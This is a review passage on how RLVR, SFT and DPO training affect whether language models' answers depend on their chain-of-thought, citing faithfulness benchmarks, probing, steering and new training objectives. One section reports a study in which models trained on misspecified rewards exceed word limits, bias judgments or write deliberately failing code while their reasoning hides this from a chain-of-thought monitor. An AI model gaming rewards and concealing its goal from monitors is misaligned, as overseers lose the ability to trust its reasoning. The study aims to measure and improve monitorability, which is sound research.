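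Written reasoning can nearly disappear if it doesn't help. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the checking program with the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, which allows training on questions with long, open-ended answers. On those questions, the chain of thought shrank to about ten tokens, including formatting, and never recovered. The paper suggests that shorter chains happened to earn more reward early in training, and that a long answer may leave room for the model to work things out as it writes.

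### Causal chains in reasoning models

Fu and colleagues report that RLVR brings models closer to the ideal causal chain than any other method they examined. They tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each, giving 30 model-task pairs per group.

| Structure | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | 23% | 30% |
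| Isolation | 27% | 3% |

QwQ-32B relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and DeepSeek-R1 combined RLVR with other training. These two models had causal chains on 83% of their tasks, compared with half for the distilled models.

The gap between 30% and 63% partly reflects which models are in each group. The ordinary models include GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, which are much older than any of the reasoning models. A fairer comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, which have the same base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had causal chains on three tasks, and QwQ-32B had them on five.

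The test also counts a reasoning model as having a reasoning path if either its exploratory passage or its orderly steps affect the answer. Ordinary models write only the steps, so they have one chance to meet this criterion rather than two.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. It deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91% and 93% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper attributes this difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

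That conclusion depends on doubtful labels. The two R1 models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the sizes of R1's distilled versions, which learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning. The paper also classes the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok-4 as not RL-trained. xAI has not disclosed the training method, so the paper bases this label on the model's behaviour, which the training is supposed to explain. Nemotron-Ultra, which the paper also places outside the RL-trained group, scored 89%.

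### One training run, task by task

Comparing one model before and after training avoids some of these problems. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 2,000 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. Average accuracy on the six test tasks rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and the number of causal chains rose from one to four.

| Task | Reasoning path: before | After | Direct path: before | After | Structure after training |
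|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% | 93.8% | 7.2% | 20.4% | Full connection |
| Multiplication | 72.3% | 72.4% | 6.3% | 9.0% | Full connection |
| MATH500 | 90.2% | 72.9% | 13.1% | 0% | Causal chain (new) |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% | 39.2% | 11.2% | 1.5% | Causal chain (new) |
| FOLIO | 58.1% | 46.0% | 3.8% | 0% | Causal chain |
| LogiQA | 27.3% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% | Causal chain (new) |
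| Average | 61.2% | 58.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% | |

All three new causal chains appeared because the planted suggestion no longer had a significant effect. On LogiQA, a drop in that effect from 3.1% to 1.9% was enough to change the label. The reasoning path became clearly stronger only on Addition, and without that task its average fell from about 60% to 52%. Addition was also the task where the wrong suggestion did much more harm than before.

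The drop in the direct path on MATH500 and ProofWriter is harder to dismiss. The model was trained only on mathematics, but it also followed wrong suggestions less often in a logic task. The run gives some evidence that RLVR weakened the direct path outside arithmetic, but no evidence that it made answers depend more on the written steps.

Fu and colleagues also trained the base version of the same model and saved several checkpoints from each run. The next table gives averages across the six tasks. The averages for the intermediate checkpoints and the whole base run are simple means of the published figures.

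| Starting model | GRPO steps | Reasoning path | Direct path | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 0 |
| Base | 600 | 67.8% | 15.1% | 1 |
| Base | 1,000 | 62.8% | 11.1% | 0 |
| Base | 2,000 | 64.9% | 15.4% | 2 |
| Instruct | 0 | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Instruct | 200 | 53.0% | 7.7% | 2 |
| Instruct | 1,000 | 63.1% | 12.8% | 3 |
| Instruct | 2,000 | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 |

Applied to the base model, RLVR greatly strengthened the reasoning path, mainly on Addition (from 5% to 98%) and Multiplication (from 48% to 80%). But Alibaba's instruction tuning had produced a similar average, 61%, without RLVR. Much of the gain may come from learning to respond to the prompt in the expected way, which either kind of training can teach.

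In the instruction-tuned model, the number of causal chains rose from one to three by step 1,000, but the average direct effect worsened from 7.5% to 12.8%. Most of the increase in direct effect came from Addition, where it reached 58% before falling to 20%.

Fu and colleagues argue that causal structure improves because the model relies less on irrelevant details. In the instruction-tuned run, the relative drop in accuracy from adding irrelevant numbers to MATH500 problems shrank from 39% to about 17%.

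Across both runs, changes in the size of this drop and in the number of causal chains had a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.065), which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Together, these values imply eight data points. Two of those would be the starting checkpoints, where both changes are zero by definition. The other six come from only two training runs, so they are not independent. The correlation is therefore weak evidence, although Fu and colleagues call it robust.

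The results might also differ in another training run. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning for accuracy with three random seeds and found more variation between those runs than between different reward objectives. The choice of seed alone could easily change an average effect by two or three points.

### Tasks that the model can learn without reasoning

A larger experiment tested the same instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model on far more tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied RLVR to 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can check. (This is a different group from the one that surveyed supervised fine-tuning.)

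They cut the chain of thought off after each token and recorded the probability of the model's final answer. If the full chain has T tokens, and p_k is the probability after the first k, then

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the answer has a probability of 90% after both the partial and the full chain, the divergence is zero. If the probability is 20% after the partial chain and 90% after the full one, the divergence is 0.28 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 0.69. A score near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason.

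Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

In geometry problems, training produced reasoning chains with concrete slopes, line equations and intersections, and the answers came to depend more on those chains. In a matrix task, accuracy improved while the chains shrank to general plans that restated the required operations without carrying them out.

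Yu and colleagues suspected that the model was learning some tasks without using its reasoning, so they trained separate copies that had to answer immediately, with all other settings the same. On tasks where the original model's reasoning chains had become both unimportant and uninformative, the direct-answer copies did as well or slightly better, averaging about five points higher. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better.

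This fits Wen and colleagues' formula. If a model can learn to rotate a matrix directly, its chance of success hardly depends on what it writes, so the reward does little to improve the steps. The direct-answer copies show that a model could reach the answer without written reasoning. They don't prove that the reasoning copies also bypassed their written steps, but the low causal importance of those steps suggests that they did.

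### Following the inserted reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether models stay consistent with reasoning that contradicts their own. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking and let the model continue.

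They call the conclusion that a piece of text supports its stance. For a result to count as faithful, it must meet two conditions:

- **Consistency:** the reasoning, any explanation and the answer keep the same stance, or the model openly identifies what was wrong with the earlier text. This applies to the responses both with and without the inserted argument.
- **Influence:** the inserted argument changes the stance of either the model's new reasoning or its answer.

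The test includes only cases where the inserted argument contradicts the model's original reasoning. For example, a model might normally calculate the triangle's perimeter as 30, while the inserted argument has a hypotenuse of 16 and therefore a perimeter of 33.

| What the model does next | Consistent | Influenced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 33 and answers 33 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Accepts 33 in its reasoning, then answers 30 without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
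| Starts again and reaches 30 without mentioning the error | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Says the hypotenuse should be 13, then answers 30 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last row follows from the published formula, although the paper acknowledges elsewhere that a model can faithfully reject a stance. A model that learned to catch errors and explain them could therefore lose points for good reasoning. But across the twelve models in the main test, the most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion, and lack of influence was less common, so open corrections probably don't explain most of the low scores.

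Han and colleagues studied training by comparing released versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Xiaomi's MiMo and the open Olmo 3. The table gives the percentage of faithful results.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Faithfulness fell by 13.7 points in MiMo and 10.5 points in Olmo when reinforcement learning followed SFT. The share of problems that qualified for the test stayed similar, so a difference in samples is not an obvious explanation. But reinforcement learning applied directly to the MiMo base model made almost no difference. The decline therefore seems to depend on the combination of stages or on the details of each training recipe.

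Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the whole decline in Olmo. The comparison does not separate the effect of RLVR from that of the DPO stage before it. After DPO, Olmo's summaries were already misreporting more of the claims it rejects.

Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards encourage correct answers and tidy formatting but not consistency. They took a reward for visible reasoning steps from an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 and used it to score responses from four distilled models. Consistent responses averaged 0.63 and inconsistent ones 0.67. The reward therefore doesn't favour consistency, but it can't explain these four models' behaviour because they were not trained on it.

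Fu and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with the RFEval result more than their figures do. Both experiments insert errors to test whether a model's output follows its reasoning, and in both, the output of the instruction-tuned or fine-tuned model followed its reasoning somewhat less after RLVR. The improvement Fu and colleagues report came from resisting suggestions in the prompt, which RFEval does not test.

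### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

In these experiments, the program was meant to reward what the question asked for. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what happens when it rewards something else. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point with a GRPO-style method and groups of eight. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a misspecified reward in one of three tasks:

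- **Length:** the prompt sets a word limit, but only responses that exceed it earn the reward.
- **Judging:** the model scores two responses that people liked equally, and earns more for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- **Coding:** the prompt requests a correct program, but the program must pass some tests and fail others to earn the reward.

The models with the wrong reward produced the unwanted behaviour in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the control models. Another language model read the instructions and the chain of thought, without the output, and judged whether the model that wrote it was pursuing a different goal. It flagged only 18% of the unwanted outputs. These results are averages over three starting models and three random seeds.

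In the length task, the written reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, even when the output was three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful evidence, such as a draft of the program.

This can happen even when the instructions and the reward don't contradict each other. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the reasoning became less informative in two of the three models. The third model often listed many topics to cover, which gave the monitor a clue that the response would be long.

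The written reasoning may still have affected the output. Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' chains to the untrained base model and had it write the final output. In the judging task, the base model also tended to favour Gemini, because the chain often ended with a score, which the base model copied. In the length task, chains that listed many topics led it to write too much. As with hidden hints, such reasoning can cause the output without revealing the goal.

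Yan and Hewitt made the goal visible by generating a description of the reward from earlier training responses and adding it to half of the prompts in a new run. The monitor then flagged 85% of misaligned responses, up from 18%, but it also flagged more responses from correctly trained models, particularly in the judging task.

### Reconciling the results

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between needing a chain of thought and being constrained by a wrong one. Truncating or deleting the reasoning tests whether a model needs it, and inserting errors tests whether a wrong chain constrains the answer. A model could depend on its written working to multiply two numbers and still correct a digit that somebody changed. RLVR rewards this combination, because both working through the problem and correcting mistakes lead to more right answers. It could therefore make answers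 depend more on the written reasoning when measured by truncation or deletion, and less when measured by inserted errors.

This can't explain why answers depended less on reasoning in many of Yu and colleagues' tasks, because they also tested whether the model needed its reasoning. The choice of tasks is a better explanation. Yu and colleagues trained their model on the same kinds of problems they tested, so it could learn to solve them without written steps. Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested mostly arithmetic and logic, so their model had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts for the test tasks.

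Faithfulness in RFEval also varied by type of task. After SFT and reinforcement learning, MiMo was faithful in 86% of legal problems but only 7% of mathematics problems. Han and colleagues suggest that a mathematical error forces a model to change its reasoning before it can finish, while a legal argument can support several conclusions. A model trained to reach a single correct answer would therefore be more likely to abandon a flawed mathematical argument, and it often does so without explanation.

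The effect of RLVR also depends on the starting model. It strengthened the reasoning path when Fu and colleagues began with a base model that responded poorly to their prompts, but not when they began with the instruction-tuned version. In MiMo, RLVR reduced faithfulness when applied after SFT but hardly changed it when applied directly to the base model.

Other tests measure whether a model discloses what influenced its answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. They also found evidence that reward models make responses less faithful. A program that checks only the answer does not penalise a model for disclosing that it used a cue.

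Yan and Hewitt's models had no such cue to report, because their unwanted behaviour came from a training reward that the prompt never mentioned. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mostly reason about what is in the prompt while still learning to maximise the reward. If so, a model's written reasoning can mention a professor's suggested answer fairly often and still contain almost nothing about a habit the model learned in training.

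## What changes inside the network

A habit that is never mentioned in a model's written reasoning must still affect the output through the numbers the model computes for each token. Researchers can read and alter these numbers in open models to look for the internal changes behind the behavioural results.

### Two routes to the answer

A model refines its internal state for each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads bring information from the states of earlier tokens into the current one. When the model writes its answer, the heads can take information from the question and instruction, from the written steps, or from both.

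In the earlier yes-or-no example, attention to the question would carry the evidence q, and attention to the steps would carry s. Training could make the steps appear less influential by raising q or lowering s. It could also lead the model to write steps that contain less useful information.

These routes don't exactly match the arrows in the causal diagrams. Suppose a model writes "the hypotenuse is 13" while solving the triangle question. Its internal state at "13" depends on all the preceding text, including the question. A head that attends to that position could pick up the written 13, or a total of 30 that the model has already worked out. Blocking attention to the step removes both. Changing the text to 16 replaces the written number, but the model may still store the 30 at that position, so the two interventions can give different results for the same model.

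### Reading internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a model's internal states, such as whether a column of an addition produces a carry. If the probe does much better than chance on new examples, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it. For example, a state might hold one total computed from the question and another computed from the written steps, while the model's answer depends only on the total from the question. A probe could read both totals, but changing the one from the steps would not change the answer.

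*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) used probes to compare transformers (the type of network used in language models) trained with and without reasoning traces. Without a trace, the answer gradually became readable and was clearest near the last layer, whereas with a trace in the context it was readable at every layer. The written steps seem to have replaced much of the computation in the layers, although a trace that already states the answer would also make the answer readable at every layer.

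A probe can also succeed where the model fails even when the information reaches the model's output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a simple example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. A model always gives option A a score of 0. It gives option B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always chooses A, but the right answer can be read from B's score every time.

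To test whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the network. They can add a chosen direction to the internal states (steering) or copy in part of a state from another run (patching). A successful intervention shows only that the information can affect the output, because the unmodified model may reach its answer in another way.

### Information that training stops using

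In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues built small networks for which they knew exactly what information the reward ignored. They generated streams of symbols from a random process with two hidden variables. In the main experiment, each symbol has one of three classes and one of two variants, so the six symbols could be written A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. One hidden variable influences the class and the other the variant.

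Four-layer transformers first learned to predict the next symbol, which requires tracking both class and variant. In post-training, each network had to choose a symbol at certain points and earned a reward of 1 if the symbol's class matched the hidden class. Information about the variant therefore did not help it earn the reward.

Li and colleagues then measured three things, each relative to the network before post-training:

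- **Representation:** how well a linear probe recovers the information about variants.
- **Use:** how much the network's choice changes between two histories with the same classes but different variants.
- **Allocation:** how much of the variation in the internal states this information accounts for.

They call information erased if representation falls. It is rerouted if representation stays high but use falls, and rescaled if only allocation falls.

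| Training | Representation | Use | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong divergence penalty (β = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty (β = 0.04), or DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |

(The representation column covers the information that helps to predict the next symbol. A part that matters only for later symbols faded more, to 0.75 after SFT.)

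SFT and reinforcement learning with the strong penalty reached almost the same reward, 0.693 and 0.691. After SFT, the network still contained the information but had nearly stopped using it to choose, whereas after reinforcement learning with the penalty it used the information as much as before.

The penalty has this effect because, as in RLHF, training to the exact optimum multiplies the starting probabilities of equally rewarded choices by the same factor. If a network starts at 30% for A1 and 10% for A2, A1 stays three times as likely. If the history favoured A2 instead, A2 stays more likely. The SFT labels, by contrast, came from a demonstrator whose choice of variant did not depend on the history. A network that learns to write A1 whenever the class is A does not need to use its information about variants.

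The network's low use of the history after SFT therefore depends on the labels. If the demonstrator had chosen variants according to the history, the network would presumably have learned to keep using it.

Information can also become hard to use again while remaining readable. Li and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear output to report the hidden variable behind the variants. This training took about 150 to 250 steps for the original networks and 230 to 430 for those trained with a penalty. After SFT, 2,000 steps were not enough. Erasure was much rarer, taking 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights. It affected only information that was not needed for the reward or for next-symbol prediction.

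### From small networks to written reasoning

The small networks make one choice at a time and write no reasoning. Li and colleagues also tested language models, but gave them prompts with artificial streams of symbols. In three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, the hidden variables were about as readable after post-training as before.

They then trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO to choose letters, again rewarding only the class. The models returned to their original preferences between variants when training included a divergence penalty, but these preferences became ten to twenty times as strong without one. The small transformers had instead settled on one variant per class, regardless of history. Li and colleagues can't explain why the language models differed. They also didn't repeat the SFT comparison in a language model, so they have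 no result there to compare with the fall in use to 0.15.

The result could still be relevant to written reasoning in tasks that a model can solve from the question alone, where it can earn the reward without using its written steps. SFT might then leave the content of those steps readable but stop the answer from depending on it. This would resemble the shortcuts that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues suspected in their matrix problems.

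The earlier argument that a divergence penalty can leave s, the evidence from the steps, unchanged also applies to RLVR. A program that checks only the final answer gives a particular answer the same reward whether the chain before it is correct or corrupted, so at the exact optimum the penalty would preserve the steps' influence on the answer.

The penalty would preserve the influence of an irrelevant suggestion in the same way. It preserves only the starting model's behavior, so if SFT had taught the model to ignore its reasoning steps, later training with a penalty would tend to preserve that behavior.

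Li and colleagues didn't test this prediction on written reasoning. Many current training recipes also leave out the penalty. For example, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has none.

### Recall and addition in the Olmo models

Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an earlier model in that family, OLMo-2-7B, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each prompt paired names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. The base model got 194 of 400 questions wrong, the SFT checkpoint 58, the DPO checkpoint 49 and the final model 48. A probe's accuracy at identifying the correct task rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off.

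SFT therefore made this information more readable and more likely to appear in the answer. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, because here the model needs the information to answer correctly. But the test measures recall of facts in the prompt, so it can't show whether answers depend on written steps. The public release also lacks the raw data and analysis code for this comparison.

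A second experiment shows that a probe trained at one stage of training can underestimate what the model encodes at a later stage. As a version of Olmo 3 learned to write code through reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of new probes trained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe. Li and colleagues likewise found that training changed how their networks encoded information that the networks still used.

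*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether written reasoning drives the answer. It compares the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on two-, four- and six-digit addition, where the correct carries are always known.

Probes decoded the carries about equally well after SFT and after RLVR. (Dalton didn't probe the DPO checkpoint.) Changing the carries inside the network was much harder. Dalton prepared 64 pairs of problems in which swapping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. A learned swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% for the RLVR checkpoint, and direct patching never produced it. The models may store carries in a more complicated form, or the interventions may have missed the right place.

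Swapping the written reasoning between checkpoints gave a clearer result. Each checkpoint answered using chains of thought from all three. Accuracy depended on which checkpoint had written the chain, but hardly on which one read it. All three did best with chains from the RLVR checkpoint. RLVR seems to have improved the steps the model writes, and the SFT checkpoint could already use better ones. But Dalton does not rule out that the checkpoints copied a result from the chain without following the calculation.

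Dalton also blocked attention to one statement at a time, kept the rest of the chain fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions for later steps or the answer changed. Statements that applied a carry had more influence after DPO and RLVR than after SFT. Despite this greater influence, the DPO checkpoint's chains brought no comparable gain in addition accuracy.

When the models wrote their own continuations, blocking a single carry statement was only slightly more disruptive than blocking a random statement. The preceding statement usually contained the carry too. Blocking both statements disrupted the RLVR checkpoint significantly more than blocking a random pair. The SFT checkpoint showed a similar but uncertain effect, and Dalton did not establish a difference between the two checkpoints.

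The DPO result is in the opposite direction from the Mistral experiment, in which correct steps helped less after DPO. Olmo's earlier training may explain some of the difference. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Olmo's Instruct SFT checkpoint starts from a version trained on long reasoning and is then trained on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning traces removed. Those examples may have weakened the model's use of written steps, and DPO and RLVR may have restored it. Dalton also analysed only completed responses, and the RLVR checkpoint often failed to stop on six-digit problems.

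### New attention heads

SFT and reinforcement learning may also change which heads a model uses. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), Park, Jeong and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each method on the same mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the output and kept the strongest connections as a circuit. They then looked for heads in the trained model's circuit that were not in the base model's.

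SFT added many such heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO added only a few at a time, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. In a small Llama model, however, GRPO also activated many heads later in training, so the contrast may depend on how capable the starting model is.

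Park and colleagues tested the new heads by setting their outputs to zero. Removing about ten of the SFT heads sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to nearly zero. The effects were mixed in two released models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Removing the new reasoning heads lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The set has 30 problems, so these changes amount to one fewer problem solved by the smaller model and four more by the larger one.

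Even if scores collapse when heads are removed, that doesn't prove those heads specialise in reasoning. Removing heads linked to trivia questions also reduced the smaller distilled model's scores to zero, so some heads may just be needed to produce coherent text.

Park and colleagues found the heads by contrasting typical openings of the two models' responses, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the", so some of the heads may control the style of a response. None of these tests edits a written step or blocks attention from the answer to the steps, so the new heads could support the reasoning path, the direct path or both.

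### Answers settled before the reasoning

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning, a probe might be able to predict that answer from the model's internal state. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four tasks that each had two possible answers. Their probe used the state at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning began.

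They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the published figures.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms in historical statements | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Acceptability of social behaviour | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
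| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The answer was almost perfectly readable in advance on the two tasks where written steps barely helped. It was least readable on logical deduction, presumably because the models worked out more of the answer while writing. The sports task fell in between, with answers that were usually readable in advance, but the steps still improved accuracy by more than nine points.

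Cox and colleagues tested whether this early information affects the answer by steering the models along the direction the probe had found. This changed answers more often than steering in unrelated directions. Some steered models wrote false statements that supported the new answer. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence about him was plausible. Others wrote correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

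The steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so part of its effect may have come from changing the answer tokens directly. The steering results don't prove that the unmodified models' answers were fixed in advance. Cox and colleagues think the probe detects a general concept, such as "implausible", that points towards one answer.

Written reasoning can also override an answer the model reached early. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers. But on the anachronism task, a misleading chain changed more than half of every model's answers. The models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning, yet they often followed reasoning that contradicted it. In the yes-or-no example, q would be enough to give the right answer without any steps, but a misleading s could still outweigh it.

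In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, probes predicted the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it. The researchers note that their method may not work well on such models. Their experiment doesn't compare training stages.

Other probes are trained to detect when a model settles on its answer during the reasoning. *Drop the Act* (2026) trained probes on labels obtained by making a model answer partway through its chain. Their AUC on held-out data was 0.924 for GSM8K and 0.991 for MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Here too, when a probe can read the answer halfway through the chain, the earlier steps may have produced that answer and the later steps might still change it.

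### Influence along the chain

If the answer is settled partway through, corrupting a late step should matter less than corrupting an earlier one. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured the model's confidence in the right answer. Their measure uses the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's:

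confidence loss (%) = 100 × (margin with clean chain − margin with corrupted chain) / |margin with clean chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative value means the model became more confident after the corruption.

They tested three instruction-tuned models on 100 examples per task and report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain, then decays. Their detailed results are less consistent. The table gives the most influential step and its position in the chain.

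| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks lie between 70% and 85%. Two are at the final step, so no decay can follow them. Elsewhere the paper counts six steps for GSM8K instead of eight, which would move the GSM8K peaks later.

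The size of the effect varied much more than its position. On GSM8K, the average loss was 97% for Llama, 96% for DeepSeek-Coder and 61% for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, it was 21% for Llama, 84% for DeepSeek-Coder and −52% for Gemma, although all three models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. The negative loss means that damaging the chain made Gemma more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues infer that the chain distracted Gemma from an answer it had already computed.

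Deleting the later steps complicates this conclusion. A small loss can mean that the corrupted step didn't matter or, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, that the earlier steps were already sufficient. For Gemma, the deletion could have raised confidence by removing confusing text. Restoring the later steps after a corrupted one would help distinguish between these explanations.

Ye and colleagues also found that a probe could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's states with 82% accuracy, although Gemma solved none of the bracket problems. They conclude that the model represented the solution but failed to use it. However, they applied the probe at the end of each written step, and the steps include that number, so the probe may have recovered it from the text just written.

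### Which mechanisms have support

Li and colleagues' interventions show that SFT can stop a small network's decision from depending on information the network still encodes. It remains a conjecture that SFT does the same to written reasoning in language models. To test this, researchers could give a base model and its SFT checkpoint the same chain of thought, then stop the answer tokens from attending to the question in one run and to the reasoning steps in another. If SFT had made the model bypass the steps, blocking the question would disrupt the answer more in the SFT checkpoint than in the base model, and blocking the steps would disrupt it less.

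The chain-swapping experiment is evidence that RLVR changes the steps themselves, at least for addition in one model family. The evidence that RLVR also makes a model depend more on those steps is weaker, because Dalton found no significant difference between RLVR and SFT models once they wrote their own continuations.

No one has established why the Mistral DPO model makes less use of correct steps. The preference data could have changed how the heads read the steps, strengthened a route from the question to the answer, or disturbed the format of the final answer. The accuracy figures are consistent with all three explanations. The Olmo results suggest that DPO doesn't always weaken the influence of the steps.

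## Training methods that make answers depend on the reasoning

Several groups have designed training objectives to make a model's answers depend more on its written steps. If two copies of a model are trained on the same data with different objectives, and one copy's answers come to depend more on its steps, the difference is at least partly due to the objective, unless each objective was run only once and the difference arose by chance. Such results can also help explain why ordinary training sometimes weakens this dependence.

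### Counterfactual reasoning in the training data

During supervised fine-tuning, a model can learn to answer from the question without using the written steps if both support the same answer. One remedy is to add training examples where the question and the steps support different answers.

In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), Paul, West and colleagues proposed FRODO, an early attempt to make answers depend on the reasoning. *CASE* describes two modules in the method. One writes the reasoning and learns through DPO with an implicit causal reward. The other produces the answer and learns from a preference objective that ties the answer to the reasoning it receives. The answering module also receives the question, so it can still answer without using the reasoning.

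*CASE* works with a single model and adds three terms to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(X | Z) − log p(Y | Z, X) − log p(Y′ | Z, X′) − log p(Y | Z′, X) − log p(Y | ∅, X)

As before, Z includes the question. X′ is a counterfactual chain of thought that argues for a different answer, Y′. Z′ is the original prompt with a cue towards a wrong answer, and ∅ is a prompt with its content removed. The extra terms cover only answer tokens, so they don't train the model to write the counterfactual chains.

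The X′ term pairs a misleading chain with the answer that follows from it. On these pairs, a model that ignores the steps in the chain has a higher loss than one that uses them, as in the earlier yes-or-no example.

The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets and applied four tests. The first two, from Lanham and colleagues, replace the reasoning steps with dots or truncate them. The third replaces the steps with a counterfactual chain. In these three tests, a higher score means the answer depends more on the steps. The fourth keeps the steps but swaps in a different question, so a lower score is better because the answer should still follow the steps. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

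| Version | Accuracy | Dots | Truncation | Counterfactual steps | Swapped question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.2% | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.972 | 0.324 |
| FRODO | 81.4% | 0.480 | 0.235 | 0.988 | 0.086 |
| CASE, training only | 88.8% | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.998 | 0.188 |
| CASE, mask only | 84.4% | 0.560 | 0.295 | 0.978 | 0.028 |
| CASE, training and mask | 86.8% | 0.624 | 0.292 | 0.984 | 0.008 |

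(The mask is a separate component that works when the model answers.)

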